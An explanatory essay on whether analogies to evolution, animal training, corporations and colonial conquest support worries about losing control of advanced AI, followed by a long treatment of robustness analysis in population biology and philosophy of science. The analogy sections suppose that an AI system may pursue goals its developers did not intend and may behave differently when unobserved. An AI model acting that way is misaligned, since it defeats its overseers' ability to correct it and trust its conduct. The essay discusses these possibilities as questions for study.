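# Drawing conclusions about AI from several flawed analogies

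## Arguing about AI from several imperfect analogies

An argument by analogy uses a familiar case to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one. Such arguments are common in debates about advanced artificial intelligence because nobody has a long record of how machines far more capable than people behave. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons for AI, including animals, evolutionary processes, bureaucracies and nuclear weapons.

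Four comparisons recur in arguments about whether people can keep advanced AI under control: evolution, animal training, corporations and colonization. Each has a well-known flaw, but people who reason from them tend to give much the same warning, that a powerful system can come to serve aims other than those of the people who made it or have to live with it. This agreement might make the warning more credible than any one comparison could, or all four comparisons might share the same mistake.

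Some writers now argue about AI from many analogies at once. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes thirteen ways a superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability) could go wrong and pairs each with precedents from history, biology or politics. Its stated aim is to show that worries about AI concern patterns that have already done serious harm elsewhere.

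### The four comparisons

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to natural selection, which favored human ancestors who left many descendants yet produced people who use contraception. It says developers are in the same position because they keep whatever inner machinery gives the right behavior without knowing what it is. Critics answer that evolution is the wrong model of training. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a LessWrong essay, proposes dog breeding instead, in which people shaped dogs to behave well in settings that people had built.

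Animal training is the most familiar of the four analogies. A dog hears a command, does the right thing and gets a treat. The worry is that it learns to do whatever earned the treat, which may differ from what the trainer had in mind. In machine learning, however, the "treat" is a number that a program uses to adjust the system, which has no hunger to satisfy.

People create companies for limited purposes and sometimes lose control of them. The British East India Company began as a chartered trading firm and went on to raise an army, collect taxes and rule large parts of India. But a corporation consists of people, who can leak information, strike or resign.

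The colonization analogy compares humanity to the Aztec Empire, which fell to Hernán Cortés and a small force that was better coordinated and exploited the grievances of the empire's subject peoples. But Cortés came from elsewhere, whereas people build AI themselves, more or less gradually and from human writing. *Analysis of key AI analogies* distinguishes AI from visiting aliens in the same way.

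### Explaining an idea and giving evidence for it

*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes three uses of analogy. A didactic use gives a simple picture of something complicated, a heuristic use suggests a property to look for, and an argumentative use supports the belief that the property is there. Much confusion about AI analogies comes from shifting between the didactic and argumentative uses.

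Scientific American has used dog training to explain reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI system by scoring its actions. The command, the behavior and the treat help a new reader grasp the idea quickly. The explanation succeeds if the reader comes away understanding the method, even if dogs and AI systems differ in every other respect. But a writer who offers the dog as evidence wants the comparison to make readers think it more likely that AI systems will behave in some particular way. Then the differences between dogs and AI systems matter a good deal, and so does why the writer picked dogs.

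A vivid comparison can change people's minds without giving them any evidence. The Institute for Law & AI describes a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "beast" readers leaned toward law-and-order responses. The "virus" readers gave more weight to measures like those used in public health, although a smaller majority of them still favored law and order.

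An analogy can also justify investigating a claim even when it falls well short of making the claim probable. Darwin wrote in a letter of 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which he thought enough to justify testing whether the hypothesis explained the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* treats showing that an idea deserves investigation as a distinct aim, one that doesn't require assigning the idea a probability. The AI analogies do this fairly well despite their flaws. One case in which a blind process of selection produced creatures with aims of their own is enough to show that such things happen. The flaws matter more in the harder dispute over whether the analogies make it likely that AI will also develop aims of its own.

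### Source, target and disanalogy

The known case in an analogy is usually called the source, and the case under discussion is called the target. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set analogies out as a table with a column for each. The contents fall under three headings, in terminology that goes back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy covers the known likenesses, and the negative analogy covers the known differences. The neutral analogy covers facts about the source that may have counterparts in the target, though nobody knows yet. The dog analogy is laid out this way below.

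| | Source: a dog in training | Target: an AI system in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The trainer rewards certain behavior, and the dog does it more often. | Developers score behavior, and high-scoring behavior becomes more common. |
| Negative analogy | The dog inherits appetites and eats the treat. | The system has no stomach, and the score only steers changes to its internal settings. |
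| Neutral analogy | A dog that keeps off the sofa in company may climb up when alone. | Nobody knows whether a system far more capable than today's will keep to its training where no one can check. |

In an analogical argument, we infer from the first row that an item in the bottom row also holds for the target, despite the second row.

Counting similarities and differences does not settle whether an analogy supports a conclusion, because some differences are irrelevant, such as dogs having fur and AI systems not. A disanalogy here is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion drawn, so the same difference can be a disanalogy for one argument and irrelevant to another. No AI system eats its reward, which counts heavily against the inference that AI will crave reward as a dog craves biscuits. This difference counts much less against the inference that rewarding behavior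 under observation does not settle how an AI will behave unobserved.

A similarity can also be irrelevant to the conclusion drawn from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is the same length as" among line segments, but the fact that swans gather in flocks is no reason to expect segments of equal length to do so.

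Some differences between the things being compared even strengthen an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now, but the warmth made life there more likely. Similarly, in the analogy between AI and colonization, software can be copied at will while Cortés could not copy himself, but this difference is no reason to worry less about AI. Anyone who objects to an analogy because of a difference therefore has to say whether that difference weakens or strengthens the conclusion.

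### Why agreement might count

Textbooks on reasoning commonly include the rule that an argument is stronger when several analogies support its conclusion. The encyclopedia lists this rule among the standard guidelines, which it describes as often too vague to be of much help. The rule doesn't specify when agreement between analogies strengthens the conclusion and when it adds no support.

In *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021), the philosopher Margherita Harris illustrates the condition by imagining that she steps on a bathroom scale and it reads 300 pounds, far more than she expected. The scale may be broken, so she tries several others from different manufacturers and suppliers, and they all read 300. Weighing 300 pounds would explain every reading, whereas if she weighed less, all the scales would have to be wrong by the same amount for unrelated reasons, which is hard to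 believe. She reasonably concludes that she weighs 300 pounds.

This is triangulation, which means supporting one conclusion by several different routes, each of them fallible. None of the scales has to be especially good, but the argument assumes that they are unlikely to all share a fault, and Harris notes that it fails without that assumption. Suppose all the scales came from one production line, where a badly set machine made each of them read forty pounds too high. They would agree perfectly, and the readings after the first would add almost no evidence. Their agreement would still rule out chance, but the factory fault could explain it as easily as her weight could. A shared error is a flaw like this one, which would make several analogies point to the same conclusion even if that conclusion were false.

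Agreement among analogies is weaker evidence than agreement among scales, for two reasons. First, a scale responds to the weight on it, while nothing about future AI influenced the fall of the Aztec Empire. Harris makes this point about scientific models, which are not measuring instruments either, so the truth of their shared conclusion does not by itself explain why they agree. A person who argues from history has to supply the missing connection, a general tendency that covers both the old cases and AI. Second, people who collect analogies for AI usually know beforehand which conclusion each one supports, whereas Harris did not know what the next scale would read when she stepped on it.

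### Chains and cables

Critics of AI analogies often find a flaw in each one and dismiss them all. Whether this works depends on how the analogies support the conclusion. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1868 that philosophical reasoning should resemble "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", so long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected. He contrasted this with a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable*, a study of Peirce's metaphors, opens with the remark.

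A chain of reasoning with several uncertain steps is weaker than its weakest step, as Wimsatt (1981) points out in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. Suppose an argument that humans will lose control of AI has five steps, each with a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and adding more uncertain steps lowers it further.

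Several separate arguments can support a conclusion better than any one of them alone. If three arguments each have a 40% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Showing that Cortés is a hopeless model for AI doesn't by itself weaken the argument from evolution. To undermine the whole case, a critic needs to find a flaw that several of the arguments share.

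The figure of 6.4% would be far too generous for the AI analogies, however, because it applies only when any route that holds up is enough to establish the conclusion. An analogy with dogs or conquistadors can at best shift the odds of a conclusion about AI, so the calculation has to use odds.

### Likelihood ratios and conditional independence

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

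Let the claim be that an AI system trained by reward will pursue some goal its developers did not intend, and let a reader begin with odds of 1 to 4 in its favor, which is a probability of 20%. She then considers animal training and finds that animals often pick up something other than what the trainer meant to teach. Suppose she judges this finding twice as probable if the claim about AI is true as if it is false. The ratio is 2, and

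1/4 × 2 = 1/2.

Her odds are now 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. The numbers are invented for illustration. A disanalogy that weakens the argument moves the ratio down toward 1, and at 1 the analogy leaves her odds unchanged. Only a ratio below 1 would lower her odds, which would require a case that supports the opposite conclusion.

Philosophers have a technical worry about this procedure. People knew about dogs long before they asked about AI, and strictly speaking, old knowledge cannot raise a probability that already reflects it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that analogies help set the starting odds. The sum above is best read in that spirit, as a way to keep one's judgments consistent and not as a measurement.

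Now the reader adds evolution, and suppose that it too would have a ratio of 2 if she considered it alone. If it is entirely fresh evidence she multiplies again, and her odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If it only repeats what the dogs told her, she should stay at 33%. The condition that licenses the second multiplication is conditional independence: once we know whether the claim is true, learning the result from one source tells us nothing about the result from another. In symbols, for a claim H and two results A and B,

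P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H),

and the same equation must hold when H is false.

The scales meet this condition. As long as Harris is unsure of her weight, one reading is a good guide to the next, because both depend on her weight. Once she knows for certain that she weighs 200 pounds, she already expects the second scale to read 200, and hearing that the first one did gives her no further reason to expect it.

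The worry is that, if the claim is false, the evolution and animal training analogies may both mislead for the same reason. Dogs, like people, owe their appetites to evolution. Perhaps those inherited appetites explain why both ended up with aims that neither selection nor a trainer intended, and perhaps AI systems have nothing of the kind. A reader who has heard the evolution analogy should then hardly be surprised by the animal training one, so she would have to lower the second ratio in her calculation from 2, possibly to little more than 1.

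## Why agreement among false models may count as evidence

Population biologists have long faced a similar problem. The systems they study are so complicated that every workable model is partly false, and they often have little data to check a model against. So they build several models that make different false assumptions and check which results hold across them, a method called robustness analysis. Philosophers have disputed since the 1990s whether passing this check gives a result any support. Much of the dispute applies to analogies, since an analogy is also a partly false picture of its target.

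### Generality, realism and precision

The ecologist Richard Levins gave the best-known defense of the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He first considered describing a natural community in full. That might require 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Computers of the time could not solve the equations, and the solution would have been too complicated to mean anything to a reader.

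Biologists therefore simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. Many fishery biologists give up generality, measuring one population closely and making exact short-term predictions about it. Physicists who move into ecology tend to give up realism, using simple equations in the hope that the errors will cancel. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They often worked with graphs that assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so they could predict comparisons but not exact amounts. The AI analogies give up precision in much the same way. A warning that fits dogs, trading companies and conquistadors is very general, but it can't be used to predict a date or a quantity.

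Even a loose model contains artificial assumptions, and it can be hard to tell whether a result depends on them. Maps don't pose this problem because readers know that distances on the paper stand for distances on the ground and that the colors are arbitrary. For mathematical models, Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models, "each with different simplifications but with a common biological assumption". If the models led to similar results, he called the finding a robust theorem, and he concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

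In the slogan, the "lies" are the simplifications, which differ from model to model. The models must also share an assumption that the biologist has some reason to believe, and the hope is that the result follows from that assumption. The slogan has spread widely. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end*, counts more than 2,500 citations of the paper it comes from, a surprising number of them from historians and philosophers. But without the condition about a shared assumption, the slogan sounds as if truth could come from falsehoods alone.

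### A robust result and a fragile one

Levins's example of a robust theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. They do so because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a specialist leaves 3 offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in both. If half of each generation lives in wet places and half in dry ones, the specialist averages 1.6 offspring and outgrows the generalist. If wet and dry years alternate, the specialist's population changes by a factor of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 every two years, so it dies out, while the generalist's grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

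Levins reached the theorem through three models. The first allowed only two kinds of environment, and the second allowed a continuous range. Their results agreed, but he noticed that both models identified the population that would do best but ignored genetics, so neither showed that evolution would move toward it. He therefore built a third model that included a gene, and the result still held. The third model gave stronger evidence than another variation on the first two would have, because it tested an assumption they shared.

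Levins's example of a fragile result is the claim that a species able to multiply quickly will have a smaller average population. The claim follows from the standard equation for population growth, and another biologist, Egbert Leigh, derived it from a quite different model with many predators and prey. Levins still rejected it. He argued that in both models, the number for how fast a population grows also sets how fast it crashes after overshooting its limit. Nobody had meant the number to represent crashes, and real populations may not behave that way. Adding a term for outside predators can even reverse the result. The two models agreed because both used the same number for growth and crashes, which became clear only from examining how each model produced the result.

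### Instruments, experiments and derivations

Wimsatt extended the idea well beyond mathematical models. In his account, an investigator gathers several ways of reaching a result, looks for what stays the same across them, works out how far that agreement extends and what it depends on, and explains any failures. These ways may be different senses, as when a person both sees and feels the edge of a table, or they may be laboratory procedures, psychological tests for one trait, or derivations of one theorem from different starting points. They must be at least partly independent of each other, and Wimsatt warns that if people wrongly assume this independence, they will find results that look robust but aren't.

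Dethier argues that this broad account is right to group models with instruments, and that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement among experiments. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, distinguishes experimental results, which are already observations, from model results, which people deduce and which need some further link to evidence. Analogies fall awkwardly between the two, since the history of the East India Company, for example, is an observation, but not of AI.

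### The Volterra principle

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) describes the method in four steps and illustrates them with the Volterra principle from ecology. According to the principle, a pesticide that kills both a pest and its predator makes the pest more common and the predator rarer.

The simplest model has two equations, one for the number of prey, V, and one for the number of predators, P:

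dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Prey multiply at rate r, and predators catch them at a rate that depends on a and on how many of each there are. The number b converts captured prey into new predators, and predators die at rate m. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles, but their averages over time are the values at which both rates of change are zero. Setting each equation to zero gives

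average P = r/a and average V = m/(ab).

A pesticide lowers r, because fewer prey survive to multiply, and raises m, because more predators die, so the average number of predators falls and the average number of prey rises. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 (again invented values), the averages are 100 predators and 500 prey. If the pesticide lowers r by 0.2 and raises m by 0.2, they become 80 predators and 700 prey. Prey increase because predators that die faster need more food to keep up their numbers, so the predator population can't grow until prey are more plentiful.

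A model this simple might give the result only because it is so unrealistic. Weisberg's first step is therefore to see whether different models share the result. One obvious change is to let the environment support only a limited number of prey, K, which turns the first equation into

dV/dt = r(1 − V/K)V − aVP.

The average number of prey is still m/(ab), and the average number of predators becomes (r/a)(1 − m/(abK)). With K at 2,000 and the other numbers as before, the pesticide lowers the predator average from 75 to 52 and raises the prey average from 500 to 700. But the endless cycles disappear, because they depended on the assumption that prey could multiply without limit. The pesticide's effect on the averages is therefore a robust result of the original equations, while the cycles are a fragile one.

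Modelers have replaced several other assumptions too, and the principle has held in each of the cases below.

| In the simplest model | In a later model |
|---|---|
| Prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. | The environment supports only so many prey. |
| A predator's catch keeps rising with the number of prey. | A predator can catch only so many in a given time. |
| Prey have nowhere to hide. | Prey can take cover. |
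| Equations describe whole populations. | A simulation follows individual animals. |

The last of these may be weaker evidence than it seems. It looks like the strongest because a simulation of individual animals has little in common with a pair of equations. However, *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reports an earlier argument by Houkes and Vaesen that the simulation's builders used the principle as a test, discarding a version that failed to show it in favor of a more sophisticated one that did. A model's agreement adds little evidence if someone adjusted the model until it agreed.

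The second step is to find the structure the models share that produces the result. In these models, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. Combining this structure with the result gives the conditional claim that, other things being equal, if two species regulate each other in this way, a general pesticide will increase the number of prey and decrease the number of predators.

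So far this is only mathematics. In the third step, the theorist says what the symbols stand for in the world, such as sharks and cod, or a virus and the cells it infects. The fourth step is to find out how much conditions can change before the connection no longer holds. In the simplest model, for instance, a poison that killed only prey would not change m, so the average number of prey would stay the same.

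The theorem alone does not predict what will happen in any particular place. To get a prediction, Weisberg says, a theorist must also argue that the two species there regulate each other in the required way and that nothing else interferes. Likewise, even if evolution, dog training and colonial companies all went wrong through the same mechanism, someone arguing from them must still show that AI development contains that mechanism and has no feature that prevents the usual outcome.

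### Three cases

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober published a critique of Levins's paper that still sets the terms of the debate. As Weisberg presents it, they treated robustness analysis purely as a question of logic, asking what we can conclude about the truth of a result, R, when several models all imply it. They separated three cases according to what we know about the models.

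Suppose first that we know at least one of the models is true. Then R, which they all imply, must be true, even if we cannot tell which model is right. For example, suppose the prey in a lake either hide or don't, and an otherwise correct model predicts more prey in both cases. A biologist can then predict more prey without finding out whether they hide.

In the second case, we know that all the models are false, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that their shared conclusion is true. False models can have a false consequence in common. For example, if three maps all leave out the same river, all three will show that you can walk straight across. This case is the damaging one for robustness analysis, because people use the method precisely when every model they have is an idealization.

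In the third case we do not know whether any of the models is true. Houkes and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups move around a checkerboard. Even if everyone is content when a third of their neighbors are from their own group, the two groups end up in separate neighborhoods. A later version varies how far people can see when they judge a location. If some result holds at every range of vision, we can conclude that it holds in a real city only if we have reason to think that one of these checkerboards describes the city correctly, and varying the range of vision does not give us such a reason.

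The AI analogies belong in the second case. All four have known flaws, so we cannot assume that one of them must be right and that any conclusion they share is therefore true.

The three cases show when agreement guarantees that a result is true. But evidence can fall well short of a guarantee, so the critique needs a further reason why agreement among false models counts for nothing. Orzack and Sober's reason was that robustness may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world". If a shared simplification would have produced the agreement whether or not R were true, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the agreement is not evidence for R.

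### The common core

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected that his critics had sorted models into true and false, when most models in science are partly true and partly false. He divided each model into a core, C, which all the models share and which the biologist believes or wants to test, and a variable part, V, which differs from one model to the next. The argument then runs:

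C and V₁ together imply R.

C and V₂ together imply R, and so on for the other models.

Therefore C, together with any one of V₁, V₂ and the rest, implies R.

If the variable parts cover every possibility, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. For example, prey either hide or don't, so those two cases form a complete list. Most lists are incomplete, but the wider the range a list covers, the more confident a biologist can be that C usually leads to R. Levins thought such a result might be good biology even though the mathematics was dull.

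His reply is convincing as far as it goes, though it makes the method more modest than the slogan suggested. Agreement among the models supports the claim that if C holds, R follows, but it gives no reason to believe C itself. Levins accepted this, and said that biologists use observation when they choose the core and the plausible variations, and again when they test the predictions.

Weisberg also offers a reason to trust the step from equations to real populations. Suppose a biologist watches a population for twenty generations and finds that it follows a standard growth curve. Predicting that it will stay on the curve is risky. It is much safer to say that the curve's equation will give the right numbers if the population does stay on it, because biologists have long used such equations successfully. Weisberg calls this background support low-level confirmation. In his view, robustness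 analysis only identifies theorems worth believing, and low-level confirmation supports them.

The AI analogies are weaker than the predator-prey models in both respects. People who use them usually don't state the core the analogies are supposed to share, so readers can't easily check whether evolution and the fall of the Aztecs have one in common. There is also no long record of predicting how new machines behave from how animals or companies behave, and such a record would serve as low-level confirmation. Someone who argues from several analogies can fix the first weakness by writing the core down. The second is harder to fix, and the best available substitute for the record is direct evidence that AI systems have the feature in question.

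### How much support robustness gives

Houkes and colleagues describe a general consensus that robustness alone does not show that a model's result is true of the world. Its value in combination with other evidence is more disputed. Jonah Schupbach, Harris, and Jaakko Kuorikoski and his colleagues disagree over whether and how agreement among models confirms anything. In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) argues that Levins and Weisberg defended the method against the wrong objection. Bycroft reads Orzack and Sober as worrying less about the absence of data than about whether the models were ever independent of each other.

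Lehtinen offers one of the most recent defenses, and it is restrained. Suppose a modeler derives the Volterra principle with the false assumption that prey cannot hide, then derives it again without that assumption. She now knows that the assumption wasn't responsible for the result, so she should become more confident that the mutual regulation of predators and prey was, and that the principle holds wherever that regulation does. She gains little confidence if she already expected hiding to make no difference. The gain also concerns only the link between that regulation and the principle, and Lehtinen concedes that the principle may remain poorly supported even after the gain.

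In 2025, Orzack and Sober, now with Brian McLoone, raised a further objection. If a set of equations implies a result, it does so as a matter of logic, so a perfectly logical reasoner would have been certain of the implication from the start and could learn nothing from the second derivation. Lehtinen replies that actual modelers do not see every consequence of their assumptions, so they can learn something from a new derivation. This seems right, and it makes the benefit depend on who is reasoning, since a biologist who could see immediately that hiding was irrelevant would learn nothing from the second derivation.

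Removing the assumption that the models share can be as informative as varying everything else. When climate scientists run their models without the added carbon dioxide, the models typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. If the warming had appeared anyway, the agreement of the full models would not have been evidence that carbon dioxide caused it. Analogies can be checked the same way. If people think that dogs and companies go wrong because someone rewarded an imperfect measure of what they wanted, they should also check whether things go wrong just as often when nobody rewards such a measure.

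### Many models for different purposes

People also keep several models for reasons other than confirming a shared result. Model pluralism is the position that a subject needs many models and that no single one will serve every purpose. Levins, who held a version of it, thought a good theory was usually a cluster of models, because nature is complicated, a mind can handle only a few variables at a time, and people want to understand some things and control others. Within a cluster, he distinguished alternative models, which treat the same phenomena and can jointly produce a robust theorem, from complementary models, which deal with different aspects of a problem.

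*Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) gives a further reason, based on how people search for ideas. Two people who picture a problem differently will notice different possible solutions, and they can sometimes combine what they find. For example, a cook whose soup is bland reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it and uses that instead. If the spices had been arranged by color, the cook might have ended up with cinnamon. Page adds that a different picture only helps if it captures something relevant. Sorting car parts by weight is a good way to look for fuel savings, but sorting by color probably isn't.

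These are good reasons to use several AI analogies as heuristics. Thinking about dog training may lead an engineer to ask what a scoring rule actually rewards, and the history of the East India Company may lead a legislator to ask who can revoke a charter. But the two comparisons would jointly support a claim about AI only if they were what Levins called alternative models, each bearing on the same question.

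### The diversity prediction theorem

Page also has a mathematical argument for using many models, which applies when each of them produces a number. Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd error = average error − diversity.

The crowd's prediction is the average of the individual predictions, and the crowd error is that average's squared distance from the truth. The average error is the mean squared distance of the individual predictions from the truth. Diversity is the mean squared distance of the individual predictions from the crowd's prediction.

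Suppose three people guess that a 60-pound dog weighs 40, 70 and 85 pounds. Their average guess is 65, so the crowd's squared error is 5² = 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared distances of the guesses from 65 are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The theorem holds, since 375 − 350 = 25. The crowd does far better than its typical member because one guess is too low and two are too high, so much of the error cancels.

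The equation is true of any set of numbers, but it is easy to overinterpret. Page concludes that diversity matters as much as accuracy, while Romaniega (2023) objects that the two play unequal roles. For example, if the guesses were instead 20, 70 and 105, diversity would more than triple, to about 1,217, but the average guess would still be 65. The crowd error would also still be 25, because the average error would rise by exactly as much as diversity. Spreading the guesses out helps only if it brings their average closer to the truth.

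Diversity also does not protect a crowd from a shared error. If a faulty scale had misled all three people into guessing forty pounds higher, they would have said 80, 110 and 125. Diversity would still be 350, but the crowd error would be 45², or 2,025.

This theorem describes what people gain by averaging predictions that differ, so it is not a reason to trust analogies that agree. If every prediction is the same, diversity is zero and the crowd is as wrong as each of its members. Robustness analysis concerns what people may learn when results agree, and that requires a separate argument about why they agree.

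Page gives a second formula that shows what happens as a crowd grows. For n predictors, the expected squared error of their average is

B² + (1/n) × Var + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov.

B is their average bias, Var is the average variance of their individual predictions, and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of them, which measures how much they tend to err in the same direction. Suppose there is no bias and the variance is 100. If the predictors err independently, the covariance is zero, and the average of a hundred predictions has an expected squared error of 1. If the covariance is 40, the expected squared error is 40.6, which is worse than averaging just three independent predictors. Adding more predictors cannot bring the error below 40.

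## Whether agreement works through independence or by ruling out rivals

Philosophers who treat agreement among imperfect models as evidence give two main reasons. One is that the models' errors are independent, so the models would be unlikely to agree unless their shared result were true. The other is that each new model rules out a rival explanation of the results so far. The difference matters for AI analogies because evolution, dog training, trading companies and conquest are hardly independent of each other, but one of them might still rule out an explanation that another leaves open.

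### Convenient falsehoods

The best-known argument from independence comes from three philosophers in Helsinki. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni published it in 2010 and defended it in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). They sort a model's assumptions into three kinds:

- Substantial assumptions describe the causal mechanism that the modeler wants to make claims about. In the predator-prey models, this is the assumption that the two species regulate each other's numbers.
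- Galilean assumptions leave out some other influence so that the modeler can study the mechanism alone. An example is the assumption that prey never run short of food.
- Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. The exact formula for how a predator's catch rises with the number of prey is one, since any formula simple enough to use will be false of real animals.

If a result disappears when a modeler drops a Galilean assumption, the influence it left out may matter. If the result disappears when she swaps one tractability assumption for another, it was probably an accident of the mathematics. The argument therefore concerns models that differ only in their tractability assumptions.

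One example comes from economics. In some models, firms cluster in one region when large-scale production is efficient, firms have market power and transport is cheap. In one version, the cost of transport rises in a straight line with distance, while in another, part of the goods melts on the way, as an iceberg would. Both versions correctly assume that longer journeys cost more. The straight line and the melting are false, and they count as independent if nobody has a prior reason to think that they distort the result in the same way.

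Suppose a result R is true. According to the 2010 argument, whether R follows from the core mechanism under one set of false assumptions made for convenience should be roughly independent of whether it follows under another. Agreement between models should then make us more confident that the core mechanism produces R. Kuorikoski and colleagues add that the method makes sense only if the core is reasonably realistic. They also expect a community of modelers to carry it out, because rivals have an incentive to show that a colleague's result is fragile. A writer who gathers analogies for one conclusion gets no such scrutiny until someone who disagrees looks for counterexamples.

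### Why a shared core rules out independence

Harris argues that models with a common core cannot be independent in this way. Suppose a biologist knows that spraying a field makes a pest more common, but not why. She thinks there is a 50% chance that mutual regulation is responsible. If it is, she gives each model that contains it a 90% chance of yielding this result, and if it isn't, a 10% chance. Before running any models, she gives the second one a 50% chance of yielding the result. Once the first yields it, she is 90% confident that mutual regulation is responsible, and her estimate for the second rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The numbers are invented, but any such rise means the models are not independent conditional on the result being true, since she knew it was true from the start.

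Harris then considers a more plausible condition, which requires independence only once we know that the core mechanism produces the result. A biologist who knows this expects both models to yield the result, so she learns less about the second from the first. But models of one subject usually share convenient falsehoods as well as a core, so success in the first still makes success in the second more likely. Models that share no falsehoods can violate the condition in the opposite direction. If she believes that at most one of two catch formulas is adequate, a correct result from the first suggests that it is the adequate one, which should lower her confidence in the second.

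The 2010 argument also has a mathematical gap. It relies on a proof about unreliable instruments that give random readings, but the proof does not cover instruments that reliably measure the wrong thing. Those instruments would agree with each other while all being wrong.

The objections also apply to analogies, because people choose analogies for the pattern they share. But a second case may add something without being independent of the first.

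### Ruling out rivals one at a time

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), abandons independence and starts from a case that nearly everyone accepts as good science. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation, then suspected the pollen itself, whose grains were unusually large and cylindrical. But pollen of other shapes moved too. He considered whether living matter contained a vital force, but powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. Albert Einstein explained it in 1905 by the movement of molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited the many experiments as evidence that this was right.

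These experiments were far from independent. Two tests with different pollens share the water, the microscope and much else. If a vital force caused the motion, seeing motion in one pollen would make it more likely in the next. The mineral test was valuable because it differed in one respect, that nothing in it was living.

Schupbach sets out five conditions that a new test has to meet.

| Condition | In Brown's case |
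|---|---|
| Past detections: earlier tests have produced the result. | Pollen grains jiggle in water. |
| Success: the hypothesis and a rival both explain those results. | Moving molecules would make pollen jiggle, and so would a vital force. |
| Competition: the two exclude each other, or accepting one removes the reason to accept the other. | Both could be true, but a person who accepts one no longer needs the other to explain the pollen. |
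| Discrimination: a further test would very probably give the result if the hypothesis is true, and very probably not if the rival is. | Powdered mineral should jiggle if molecules are pushing it, and lie still if the motion needs a vital force. |
| New detection: the further test gives the result. | The mineral grains jiggle. |

To make these conditions exact, Schupbach needs a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains a result e. He uses

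[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)],

which runs from −1 to 1. If h would have a probability of 40% after e occurred and 10% after e failed to occur, its explanatory power is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. It reaches 1 when h guarantees e. Discrimination requires a value close to 1 for the hypothesis and the new result, and close to 1 for the rival and the absence of that result.

A test that rules out a rival explanation is more valuable when that rival was more probable. Suppose that after the pollen experiments a physicist gives moving molecules a probability of 20%, a vital force 50% and all other explanations 30%. For simplicity, assume that these exclude each other and that the other explanations also predict that minerals will move. When the minerals do move, the vital force is ruled out, and the probability of moving molecules rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%. If the vital force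 had started at only 5% and the other explanations at 75%, the same experiment would have raised moving molecules to just 21%. Testing one more pollen would not have changed the probabilities, since every explanation predicted that it would move.

The same procedure can expose a false result. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped membranes, which biologists named mesosomes. The membranes appeared only with some methods of preparing the sample, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created them.

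### A fact about the world does not explain why models agree

Schupbach thought his account would work as well for models as for experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts it for Brown's experiments but doubts it extends so easily to models. Moving molecules push the mineral grains, which explains what Brown saw. Suppose two models of an epidemic both predict that an intervention will wipe out the disease. Even if the intervention would work, that fact did not produce the predictions, which follow from equations people wrote.

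Harris says that the hypothesis must therefore state not only that the intervention will work, but also that both models are adequate, "not by mere luck", for telling whether it will. Similarly, an event alone does not explain why a newspaper reported it, because the newspaper also needed a reliable way of finding out.

The clause about luck matters because a model can make a correct prediction from a false assumption. A model that assumes the liver breaks down a drug might predict the right level in the blood even though the kidneys clear it. Unless we have reason to think that the choice of organ makes no difference, the success is a coincidence. A hypothesis that allowed for such coincidences would only join a claim about the world to a claim about the models, and evidence for one would not support the other.

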